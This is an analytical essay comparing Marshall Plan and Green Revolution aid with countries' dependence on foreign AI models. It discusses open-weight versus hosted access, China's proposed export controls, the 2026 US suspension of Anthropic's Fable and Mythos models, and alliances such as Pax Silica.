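India's imports fell mainly because its farmers began growing new kinds of wheat. Plant breeders in Mexico, in a programme backed by the Rockefeller Foundation, had developed short-stemmed varieties that yielded much more grain with enough water and fertiliser. India ordered 18,000 tons of the seed for a little over $2.5 million, then the largest seed purchase in the world, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The seed cost about half of one per cent of the value of the American grain.

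Farmers can sow part of a wheat harvest the next year without a president's approval, whereas a shipment of grain can be eaten only once. The U.S. Department of Agriculture found that output of the new wheats in India and seven other countries rose from 1.6 million tons in 1966 to 22.7 million in 1970. Know-how also mattered, as it did in Italy. Many early trial plots on the subcontinent came up sparse, while those tended by two scientists who had trained in Mexico thrived.

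The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone disputes that this made India self-sufficient. In The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint*, he calculates that Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser per ton of food in 1965 and 44 in 1980. India had replaced almost free wheat with fertiliser bought with scarce foreign currency, and in 2022 it spent $17.3 billion on fertiliser imports. This is a fair objection to the word "self-sufficient", but a country that buys fertiliser from several sellers with its own earnings is in a stronger position than one waiting for a single government to release next month's food.

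The grain also gave India time to build lasting capacity of its own. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, argued in a later *Memorandum* to the president that without the grain India would probably have to cut the fertiliser imports and development spending that would raise future harvests.

An open-weight model resembles the seed in some ways. Anyone can copy it, the supplier can't take it back, and it is useless without other inputs, in this case chips and electricity. Hosted access resembles the grain. Encouragingly, India did not give up its foreign policy for food even when it faced famine. But it was a large country that Washington did not want to lose to Moscow, and it could buy wheat from Canada. A small state that relies on one of two or three frontier AI suppliers has fewer choices. Johnson also could not starve India for long without disgrace. Switching off an AI service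 would look less cruel, so recipients might find the threat easier to believe.

In a message to Congress, President Johnson said that hungry nations should become able to grow or buy their own food, and that aid would decline as they did. Much of the American pressure on India was therefore meant to make it need America less. An AI leader that hopes to stay ahead, by contrast, has a reason to keep recipients dependent.

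### Living with dependence

Many specialists think the worry about dependence rests on an impossible standard. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the think tanks Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies the layers where it depends on others, spreads its purchases among several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that make switching easy. Both institutions take donations from large technology companies that sell these services, though Brookings says donations do not influence its findings. The claim about control is hard to dispute in any case, since even the United States relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips and on a Dutch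 company, ASML, for the machines that print them.

Song and colleagues go further and argue that staying away from frontier AI is one of the greatest threats to a country's sovereignty, because a country without the best systems will be poorer, less able to defend itself, and dependent on those that have them. This is a strong argument. The office that refuses the hosted model stays independent and keeps its 50 clerks, but it still has a queue, while the office across the border handles three times as many claims.

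But "interdependence" covers very different relationships. Washington has little to fear from its reliance on ASML because ASML's machines contain American technology, so each side could hurt the other badly. Few recipients of AI aid would have comparable leverage. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, lists what they might use: critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data, or a market too big for suppliers to lose. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could use its size to demand better terms. The Stanford memo cautions that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere. Leverage can also disappear when the supplier's needs change, as India's did when the United States no longer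 had surplus wheat to get rid of.

Buying from several suppliers also helps, although Malaysia's experience suggests that one supplier's government may object to another supplier. Smaller states could pool their purchases and build what the Stanford memo calls a "third stack", which would combine open-source models with varied hardware as an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. They would have to agree on common standards first, and Washington could tempt individual states away with separate deals.

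The same memo reports that most governments want "AI agency", the ability to make their own choices, rather than complete self-sufficiency. The demand grew after the American government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, which many abroad took as proof of a "kill switch". A sensible way to get some agency is to identify the work that a "good enough" model can do and keep it at home, using a frontier model only for work that needs one. Suppose the benefits office had kept an older open-weight model on its own computers, and the ten clerks could process 1,500 claims a day with it. Losing the hosted model would then have halved the office's output instead of nearly ending it, and the office would still have processed more claims than it did at the start.

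### China's models and China's controls

Chinese companies have made this sort of fallback much easier to get. Since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have spread abroad because they are cheap and keep improving. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without permission from the US or China. This is probably the best practical option for countries worried that the US could cut off their access to AI.

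But access to the next model is less certain than access to the last one. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban the export of some technologies and require permission for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned group includes core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. It quotes a Chinese researcher who says that "important" large models would need permission.

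The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps, online software services, or the interfaces that let one company's program call another's. They also would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement.

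So far the open releases have continued. On 22 October, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The draft might amount to little more than paperwork, but it leaves foreigners freest to use Chinese AI as a hosted service, which they cannot keep. Beijing apparently shares the view of hosted access held by American advocates of controlled sharing, which suggests that the preference comes mainly from being a leading AI power, whichever country that is.

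Even under a complete ban, countries could keep using the models they had already downloaded. But in the numerical example, an open-weight model with no successor lost nearly two-thirds of its competitive value in two years. Countries that plan to rely on Chinese models therefore need Beijing to keep approving new ones.

### AI as a teacher

The best defence of hosted access is that an AI model, unlike a loom, can teach people skills. It can teach programming, explain how to maintain a power grid, or help a small manufacturer fix its production line. People keep what they learn from it, and what they build with it, after the service ends. The benefits office could spend its first year using the hosted model to write ordinary software that checks claims against the rules. It would own that software and could run it on cheap computers. On this view, hosted access adds to a country's own capacity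 if the country uses it to build services rather than to run them.

The argument plausibly describes what recipients could do, but letting the model do the work is usually easier. People who never have to solve a problem themselves may not learn how. Access is also uneven. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet. And if AI systems become much better than people at most skilled work, skills learned from them may not be worth much to a country that has lost the systems.

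The Marshall Plan's designers deliberately tried to build recipients' own capacity. An AI donor could do the same by paying for software that the recipient owns and for engineers who can maintain it. The recipient could check the results cheaply. For example, an office that uses a hosted model to handle claims could turn the model off for a week each year and count how many claims the office still handles.

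## What did the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models show?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from all foreigners, including those from allied countries, and the company ended up switching them off for everyone. According to Chavez's Lawfare article *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to take a working AI model off the market.

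### Nineteen days without Fable

The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are versions of the same system. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June.

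Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its older models remained available.

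The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, after Amazon researchers reported a way to do so. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models already on the market could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also trained a new filter to block the technique, so there was a real problem to fix.

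The order came just after the European Commission presented a plan to reduce the EU's reliance on American technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical systems. Many people had thought a cutoff was unlikely. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press argued that a president was unlikely to do it because even hinting at it could damage both the alliance and the American technology business.

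After 12 June the idea seemed much less remote. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said that Europe could not keep building on access "that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". Semafor reported that the restrictions had united European leaders in calling for frontier models of their own. They included one from the French far right, which seldom agrees with Brussels.

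G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported, from diplomatic sources, that delegates had discussed exempting a small number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. These discussions were mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Sources told The National (2026) that one argument for the scheme was that G7 members could use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology should be available to all countries. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI firms might lose value if they could turn off access like a light (Newsday, 2026).

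The summit's joint statement promised closer coordination on AI, but the scheme was still under discussion. The phrase reappeared on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could give Mythos 5 back to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the letter, which left the ban on Fable 5 in place. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The allies who had asked for that status at Evian had not yet received it.

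The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after its suspension. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them early, among other conditions. The company also offered officials early access to test its future models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access again. Allied governments had pleaded for access, but Washington and Anthropic settled the terms for restoring it.

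### What allies got afterwards

After Fable 5 was restored, the question of who could use Mythos 5 remained open. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on Politico's reporting to describe how the United States was deciding which allies could use the most capable models for cybersecurity. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, were allowed even to evaluate Mythos. When NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, allies' access barely featured on the official agenda, although an alliance that plans its defence together might seem the natural place to discuss it.

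The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, before the suspension, that Anthropic was about to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. The European Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, and the agency still lacked the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA had it within about a week.

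The export controls cannot account for the whole three-month delay, because they lasted less than three weeks. ENISA and Anthropic were negotiating for much of the time. Anthropic was also consulting the US government about which foreign organisations to admit, so the government may have had some influence over the pace even after it lifted the order. An allied agency needed the agreement of a private company and at least the tolerance of that company's government, whereas Marshall aid had required only the US government's agreement.

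Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington in the summer to sign the declaration on Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), his main request was a guarantee of continued access to advanced American chips and models. He did not get even an informal guarantee.

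### A kill switch or a blunt instrument

Many Europeans took the episode as proof that Washington can cut off access whenever it likes. The order came without warning or published evidence, it treated Germans and Japanese like any other foreigners, and no treaty or contract stopped it. The "trusted partners" idea would not change this much. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, pointed out that access would become a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, and allies would compete for places on the list. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concluded that people who defend networks need alternatives because the United States can act alone.

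Nick Reiners, also writing for CEPA, thinks the fear is overblown. In his account, officials panicked about a security flaw and used export controls because they had no other tool. A government that wanted to bully its allies would have had better ways to do it than ordering one of its most successful companies to shut down its own product.

Reiners is probably right about the June suspension. A threat normally comes with a demand, but the order named no country, and no foreign government received a demand. The order also cut off Americans, and it ended once Anthropic had satisfied officials about the flaw.

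Another possible motive, hostility toward Anthropic, also has little to do with allies. The company had been feuding for months with the Defense Department, which declared it a supply-chain risk in March after talks over the military use of its models broke down. The feud may have made officials less patient. But the administration also persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, which suggests that officials were not worried only about Anthropic's models.

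The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what Washington can do and the second is about why it acted. Reiners largely accepts the first, writing that Washington wants loyalty from its allies while reserving the right to use its dominance when that is convenient. The refusal to give the EU a guarantee also fits badly with the more comforting reading, that the shutdown was a mistake made with a clumsy tool. If it was, promising not to repeat it against allies should have been easy. But Washington does have one respectable reason to hold back, since it might one day discover a really dangerous flaw and need to act within hours.

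### Does the motive matter to a customer?

The immediate effect of a suspension is the same whether the official who signed the order was frightened or vindictive. If the benefits office from the earlier example had been running on Fable 5, it would have lost the model for twelve working days. With an older open-weight model as a fallback, it would have worked at half speed and finished with a backlog of 18,000 claims, or six days' normal work. With no fallback, the backlog would have been 33,600 claims.

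The motive affects how long the loss is likely to last. A security scare ends when someone fixes the flaw, but a government using access as a threat has a reason to continue until it gets what it wants. A cut-off of 250 working days would leave the office 375,000 claims behind even with the fallback. An ordinary contingency plan can cover an interruption caused by a security flaw, but one used as a threat would force a country to rebuild the service around something else.

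It also affects how a recipient can respond. India could have softened its criticism of the war in Vietnam and probably received its grain sooner. In June 2026 a European government had nothing to concede, because Washington had not asked Europe for anything. If Reiners is right, being a good ally does not protect a country from this kind of outage, which makes the explanation a little less reassuring than it sounds.

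The breadth of the order protected the allies. Washington could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, which gave it a strong reason to end the suspension quickly. Chavez recommends that future restrictions be as narrow as possible, aimed at particular uses, institutions or users. In an emergency that would plainly be better, and it would have spared most Europeans in June. But if a company can switch off one group of users and leave the rest alone, it is also easier for its government to punish one country.

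This is why the rest of Chavez's proposal matters. The United States would cut off a trusted partner only on listed grounds, such as a serious security breach or passing technology to banned users. Except in a real emergency, it would first give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and AI that essential services such as hospitals depend on would keep running. Existing American rules, by contrast, allow the government to revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Chavez wants Congress to write the limits into law eventually, because a president can cancel a policy at any time while the legal power to cut off access remains.

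The June 2026 suspension is good evidence of how fast a supply can stop, but a poor measure of the damage a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, so hardly any ministry can have reorganised its work around it, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The Marshall years are better evidence of what happens when a donor deliberately uses the supply against an ally.

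### Marshall aid and the war in Indonesia

The Netherlands was among the larger recipients of Marshall aid while it was fighting to keep its colony, the Dutch East Indies, where nationalists had proclaimed an Indonesian republic. The Americans allocated aid for the colony separately, although the Netherlands formally received it. NZPA's *Marshall Aid Halted*, a news agency report from December 1948, puts the colony's allocation up to then at about $61.8 million.

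American officials had grown uneasy about this money before they stopped it. On 10 December, the ECA told the Dutch that $74 million provisionally set aside for them was not a commitment, and that the agency would look carefully at any part meant for the Indies (Lovett, 1948, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia*). The following week, Dutch forces attacked the Republic anyway and captured its leaders, in what the Dutch government called a "police action".

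The ECA responded on 22 December by halting new purchase authorisations for Indonesia and new contracts under existing authorisations, according to a cable from Australia's embassy published as *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1948). As far as the Australians could learn, shipments at sea and contracts already signed would go ahead. The ECA justified the suspension on economic grounds, saying it could not be sure the aid would reach Indonesians or help recovery. Aid to the Netherlands itself continued.

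Critchley, an Australian diplomat in Batavia (now Jakarta), called the halt "little more than a gesture" in *Critchley to Department of External Affairs* (1948) and thought that only cutting aid to the Netherlands was likely to work. The United States had its own reasons to want the fighting to end. *Consequences of Dutch "Police Action" in Indonesia* (1949), an American intelligence assessment from January, warned that the attack had given the Soviet Union a powerful propaganda weapon and might lead to an Asian bloc hostile to the United States.

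The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949) records that on 31 March, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, that American anger over Indonesia "gravely jeopardizes" further Marshall aid to the Netherlands. Acheson opposed the Brewster Amendment, a proposal in Congress that reflected this anger, but he said support for it would keep growing until there was a settlement. Without one, he added, there was no chance that Congress would approve military supplies for the Dutch.

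Stikker replied that his government might reconsider joining the North Atlantic Treaty. His ambassador said the Dutch could accept conditions on aid if they were reasonable and applied to every recipient. Acheson answered that the issue was "hard political facts" rather than principle. This was coercion in the ordinary sense, even if Acheson presented himself as the messenger for an angry Congress.

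The Dutch signed agreements with the Indonesians on 2 November and transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949. Historians have often credited this to the threat to withhold Marshall aid. Van der Eng (1988), *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, argues from Dutch cabinet records and other primary sources that this is wrong, because neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to it in December 1948 stopped the government from going to war. That is strong evidence that the threat failed as a deterrent, but weaker evidence about spring 1949, when Acheson put weapons as well as money at risk. American pressure may well have hastened a settlement that the Dutch would eventually have had to make.

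| | Marshall aid, 1948–49 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the United States stopped | New purchases for Indonesia | A service already in use |
| What it threatened to stop | Future aid and weapons for the Netherlands | Nothing |
| Warning | At least 12 days for Indonesia, months for the Netherlands | None |
| What recipients kept | Goods delivered, at sea or under contract | Work already done, and Anthropic's older models |
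| What would restore supply | A settlement in Indonesia | A security fix by Anthropic |

When the United States deliberately pressured the Netherlands in 1949, it could threaten only future instalments of aid. The Dutch needed those instalments, but they would have kept the machines they already had, and Stikker had months to argue, bargain and threaten in return. In 2026 the United States apparently meant its allies no harm, but it still took away models they were using.

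The ECA had to keep sending goods to maintain its power over the Netherlands, and each useful machine it sent made the Dutch need the next one slightly less. With hosted access, the donor's power usually grows over time, because customers become more dependent as they use it.

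## Do an AI leader and its partners fear the same things?

Dirk Stikker told Acheson that the Netherlands might reconsider joining the North Atlantic Treaty, then signed it four days later. The Dutch government was angry with Washington over Indonesia, but its fear of the Soviet Union was stronger. Today's AI leader and its partners share no fear that strong. Washington worries most about China, many Europeans worry more about Russia, and since the June 2026 suspension a good number of governments have worried about Washington as well.

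### What Western Europe feared

At the start of 1947, West European governments named Germany as the danger in their treaties. German armies had invaded France three times in seventy years. CVCE's *The Treaty of Dunkirk* describes the pact Britain and France signed on 4 March 1947 as an alliance against a possible German attack. Some historians think Germany was partly a pretext and that the two governments already had the Soviet Union in mind.

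Many of the same governments also feared Communists at home. The French Communist Party won more votes than any other party in November 1946, and Communists sat in the French and Italian cabinets until May 1947, the month before Marshall's speech. That autumn they backed large strikes in both countries. The French and Italian governments could therefore imagine losing power to Communists allied with Moscow even without a Soviet invasion.

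In February 1948, Czechoslovakia's Communists, who already led the government and controlled the police, forced their rivals out and took complete power. Three weeks later, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, which bound each to defend the others. The preamble, as published by NATO, still mentions "a renewal by Germany of a policy of aggression", but it also promises help against aggression from anyone. *Brussels Treaty Signed*, a press report of 19 March, quotes The Times's diplomatic correspondent, who measured the decline in international relations by the difference between this treaty and the one signed at Dunkirk a year earlier.

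| Date | Treaty | Members | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1947 | Dunkirk | Britain and France | Germany |
| March 1948 | Brussels | Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | Any aggressor, with Germany named |
| April 1949 | North Atlantic | The Brussels five, the United States, Canada and five others | Any armed attack, in practice a Soviet one |

### Did the fear come before the plan?

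Some of the shared fear of the Soviet Union came before the Marshall Plan, but much of it grew alongside the plan, and partly because of it. When Marshall spoke in June 1947, Czechoslovakia was still independent enough to accept an invitation to the Paris talks. Stalin made it withdraw within days. In September the Soviet Union set up the Cominform, an organisation through which it directed other Communist parties, and told the French and Italian parties to fight the plan. The political scientist Scott Parrish, who studied Soviet records after the Cold War, argued that Marshall's offer turned Stalin from wary cooperation with the West to confrontation.

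The coup in Prague then helped the plan through Congress. On 17 March 1948, the day the five countries signed the Brussels Treaty, President Truman asked Congress to finish work on the aid bill, which became law seventeen days later. So the Soviet Union's bad reaction to the offer of aid brought the donor and recipients closer together, though they had not begun with a fully formed common enemy.

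A leader today can hope for the same sequence, in which a generous offer shows everyone who their real friends are, only if its rival behaves as Stalin did. A rival that responded with a cheaper offer would have the opposite effect, and China's open-weight models look more like such an offer.

The donor and the recipients also had different fears, even in 1949. France dreaded the German recovery that Washington wanted, but American troops reassured the French about both the Germans and the Russians, so the allies could cooperate without agreeing on which was the greater threat. Countries could also take part in the recovery programme without joining the military alliance. Of the sixteen countries that met in Paris in 1947, only ten signed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, while Sweden and Switzerland stayed neutral.

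*Empire by Invitation* (Lundestad, 1986) is the best-known account of how fear led to American influence. Lundestad argued that American power expanded more strikingly than Soviet power after the war, since Washington had influence in most of the world while Moscow had little beyond its own border areas. In Western Europe, though, much of this expansion came at the request of the Europeans, who wanted American money first and American protection soon afterwards.

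The Brussels Treaty, for example, had what Lanigan's *Brussels, Treaty of* calls a "veiled motivation". The five governments hoped that showing they would cooperate in their own defence would make Congress more willing to accept an American commitment to European security.

Not everyone in Western Europe supported the "invitation" to the Americans. In Italy's election of April 1948, 31% of voters chose the joint list of Communists and Socialists, who opposed ties to the United States. The parties that won had a domestic as well as a foreign reason to want the Americans involved. An AI leader's partners today would be less likely to depend on its help to stay in office.

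### Why a donor needs an enemy

The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994) that governments have a reason to trade more freely with allies, and less freely with rivals, than economics alone would suggest. Trade makes both partners richer, and a richer country can afford more soldiers and weapons. That extra strength makes its partner safer if the two are allies and less safe if they are rivals. The same reasoning applies at least as well to gifts.

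Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader spends $100 million on a gift that raises the recipient's income by $200 million. The leader gets $70 million back in extra trade, so it loses $30 million commercially. Now suppose it values each extra dollar an ally earns at 30 cents, because some of that dollar will help hold off a common enemy, and counts each extra dollar a rival earns as a 30-cent loss.

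| The recipient is | Cost of gift | Return in trade | Effect on leader's security | Net result for leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ally against a common enemy | −100 | +70 | +60 | +30 |
| Neither ally nor rival | −100 | +70 | 0 | −30 |
| A rival | −100 | +70 | −60 | −90 |

A gift that is worth making when an AI leader and its partners share an enemy is not worth making without one, unless the leader expects a much bigger commercial return or has another motive, such as charity.

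The leader also has to consider whether the ally will stay an ally. In this example, if the recipient might later become a rival, the gift is worthwhile only when the recipient has more than a 75% chance of staying loyal. Gowa thought this risk was smaller when two great powers dominated the world, because their allies had few alternatives. Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested the idea in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using trade between major powers over eighty years from 1905. Allies traded substantially more with each other, and the effect was stronger in the two-power world after 1945. Trade between great powers is only indirect evidence about gifts to smaller ones, but it fits what happened in 1948.

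Recipients can also consider whether a stronger leader makes them safer. The Dutch in 1949 saw a stronger America as a stronger protector because both countries feared the Soviet Union. A country that shares no enemy with the AI leader doesn't have that reason to welcome the leader's growing strength, which may itself be a threat.

### China as the common enemy

American officials would like China to be the common threat that the Soviet Union once was, and they built Pax Silica with that in mind. The alliance, which Washington announced in December 2025, covers everything from minerals to chips to models. According to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, the early signatories were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026) predicted that new members, including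 Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama, would bring the total to 24 that June.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* never mentions China, but its signatories agree to coordinate against "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices" and to protect sensitive technologies from undue access or control, which most readers will take as references to Beijing. On sharing AI, the signatories say only that they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of technologies. The declaration is not legally binding, whereas the Economic Cooperation Act was a law backed by funding.

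European governments disagreed about joining Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance. According to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour because they wanted the EU to present a united front towards Washington. France and several others asked whether membership would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called the pact colonisation. French Communists said much the same of Marshall aid in the late 1940s, but the governing parties wanted the aid.

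Supporters replied that Europe does not make enough advanced chips and could at least influence the rules from inside. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the signature, announced on 25 June, as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty. The EU joined this American alliance on AI while Washington's suspension of Fable 5 still barred EU citizens from using the best American model.

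The terms of the EU's entry show how little the two sides had agreed. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's chipmaking machines. The Commission also wanted assurances about supply. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that it joined on the understanding that an EU–US statement of August 2025 already guaranteed access to advanced chips, and that it would ask Washington to confirm this. Viola found in Washington that no confirmation was available, although the trade deal behind the statement has the EU buying at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Each side therefore gave up less than it had in 1949, since Europe could go on trading with China and the United States could still cut off Europe.

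European views of China have hardened all the same. Reiners describes how the EU came to call China a "systemic rival" and passed or proposed laws to protect its markets. Reiners adds that France and Germany now want the power to close entire markets to Chinese goods. But Europeans mostly fear losing factories, while Japan and Taiwan have more reason to worry about Chinese warships. A country that fears cheap imports may still want cheap Chinese AI, and Reiners expects many Europeans to find models such as Qwen and DeepSeek hard to resist.

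Washington has not treated China simply as an enemy either. In 2025 it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, on the theory that strict controls would hand the market to Huawei. The theory may be right, but relaxing the controls makes it harder to persuade allies to give up Chinese business for the common defence.

Opinion surveys show the same mismatch among the public. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, and a separate sample of Americans, which country posed the greatest threat to their own. The most common answer was China among Americans, at 42%, and Russia in most of the European countries surveyed. In Canada, 59% named the United States, although 55% also named it as Canada's most important ally. Pew asked about threats in general, not about AI, more than a year before the suspension of Fable 5.

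Bosticco (2026) argues in *Why the United States Needs Europe* that to outcompete China, the United States should offer its allies a stake in what it builds and stop exploiting their dependence, because Europe is a huge market and helps produce American technology. Gowa's argument would suggest the same conclusion for a leader that does take China seriously. This is the best case for a new Marshall Plan, but it assumes that Washington sees a richer Europe as adding to American strength. Much of what Washington has done suggests that it sees Europe mainly as a customer.

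### Afraid of the supplier

In June 2026 the State Department published a defence of relying on American AI, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026). In it, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argued that countries trying to build their own AI would waste their money. He imagined forty governments each funding a national champion to copy what the others were copying, in markets too small for any of them, and finishing after the technology had moved on. Helberg thinks countries should instead combine their strengths with trusted partners and build new things on shared foundations. The essay names the United Nations and "a growing number of governments" as its targets. It does not mention Europe, though Reiners reads it as a dismissal of Europe's ambitions.

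Helberg has a point that forty weak national models would duplicate effort and help nobody much, but the main example, 5G, is less convincing. When 5G mobile networks arrived, the United States had no large maker of the equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on software and services. But American operators owned the equipment they bought from the allies' companies. The United States also worked hard to keep out Huawei, because it feared what the supplier's government might do with a position in American networks. Europeans have the same fear about American AI, and as Reiners notes, Helberg does not discuss why Europe wants sovereignty.

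The essay also offers partners a strange incentive. Helberg writes that American firms, alone at the frontier, "will keep what the frontier pays", including high profit margins and control of the most important parts of the world economy. Helberg adds that great platforms create more wealth for others than they keep, but Marshall did not try to win over the French by telling them how rich American carmakers would become.

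European opinion had been shifting before this. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Europe's debate over digital sovereignty was evenly balanced until recently, and most governments hesitated to discriminate against American companies because they saw few local alternatives. The second Trump administration's hostility to the EU changed that. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), based on two private roundtables, found a "trust deficit" between the EU and the United States that had widened during 2026, though the two still had plenty in common on policy. Some of the remedies under discussion are modest. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions suggestions that American cloud services keep running for at least six months after a cut-off order to leave time for diplomacy, a grace period that customers of Fable 5 did not get.

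The EU's agreement with Canada shows that fear of the leader can push its partners to cooperate, though slowly. On 30 October 2026, the two launched an "Alliance for the Future" at a summit in Montréal. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), they promise to work together on AI infrastructure, including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute". Scott reports in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (2026) that Canada might become the EU's first "associate member".

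Scott writes that neither side explicitly referred to the United States. In fact the statement does so when it regrets American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, but the digital plans are framed more politely, as a response to geopolitical tension and economic fragmentation. By Scott's count, only three of the technology announcements had got past the proposal stage:

- The two sides had finished negotiating a digital trade agreement, which was not yet in force.
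- Their competition authorities had made a separate pact.
- Canada had joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme.

The rest would need tens of billions of dollars that nobody has yet promised. Two rich allies fear the supplier enough to start talks, but not yet enough to pay for an alternative.

A fear of the AI leader itself is harder to ease than France's fear of Germany was. France could accept a stronger Germany because the United States stayed to guard against it. No country stronger than the AI leader exists to protect its partners in the same way. The remaining options are for the leader to accept limits on its own conduct, or for its partners to become strong enough to manage without it.

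### States that will not choose

Many governments outside Europe do not want a common enemy. Several Pax Silica members do a lot of business with China, and Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia. These governments probably joined for access and investment, much as Sweden took part in the Marshall Plan without joining NATO.

*The State of Southeast Asia 2025*, from the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, surveyed 2,023 people in government, business, universities, civil society and the media. If Southeast Asia had to align with either the United States or China, 52.3% would pick the United States and 47.7% China. A year earlier, China had been slightly ahead. The respondents are not a representative sample of the public, and the question forced a choice that most of their governments are trying to avoid. But a region so evenly split, and so ready to switch, is a poor candidate for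 the kind of alliance that made Marshall aid benefit the donor. In the earlier example, the leader needed to be 75% sure of its partner's loyalty.

Research from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that for states like these, the main worries about AI were dependence, foreign firms extracting value from local data and labour, markets controlled by a few companies, and political subordination. Either China or the United States can cause all of these problems. A leader might still help such countries because it wants customers, or wants to keep them from relying on its rival. The second motive brought American money to neutral countries during the Cold War, but it encourages recipients to stay uncommitted because that keeps the offers coming.

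### Could fear of AI take the place of fear of Moscow?

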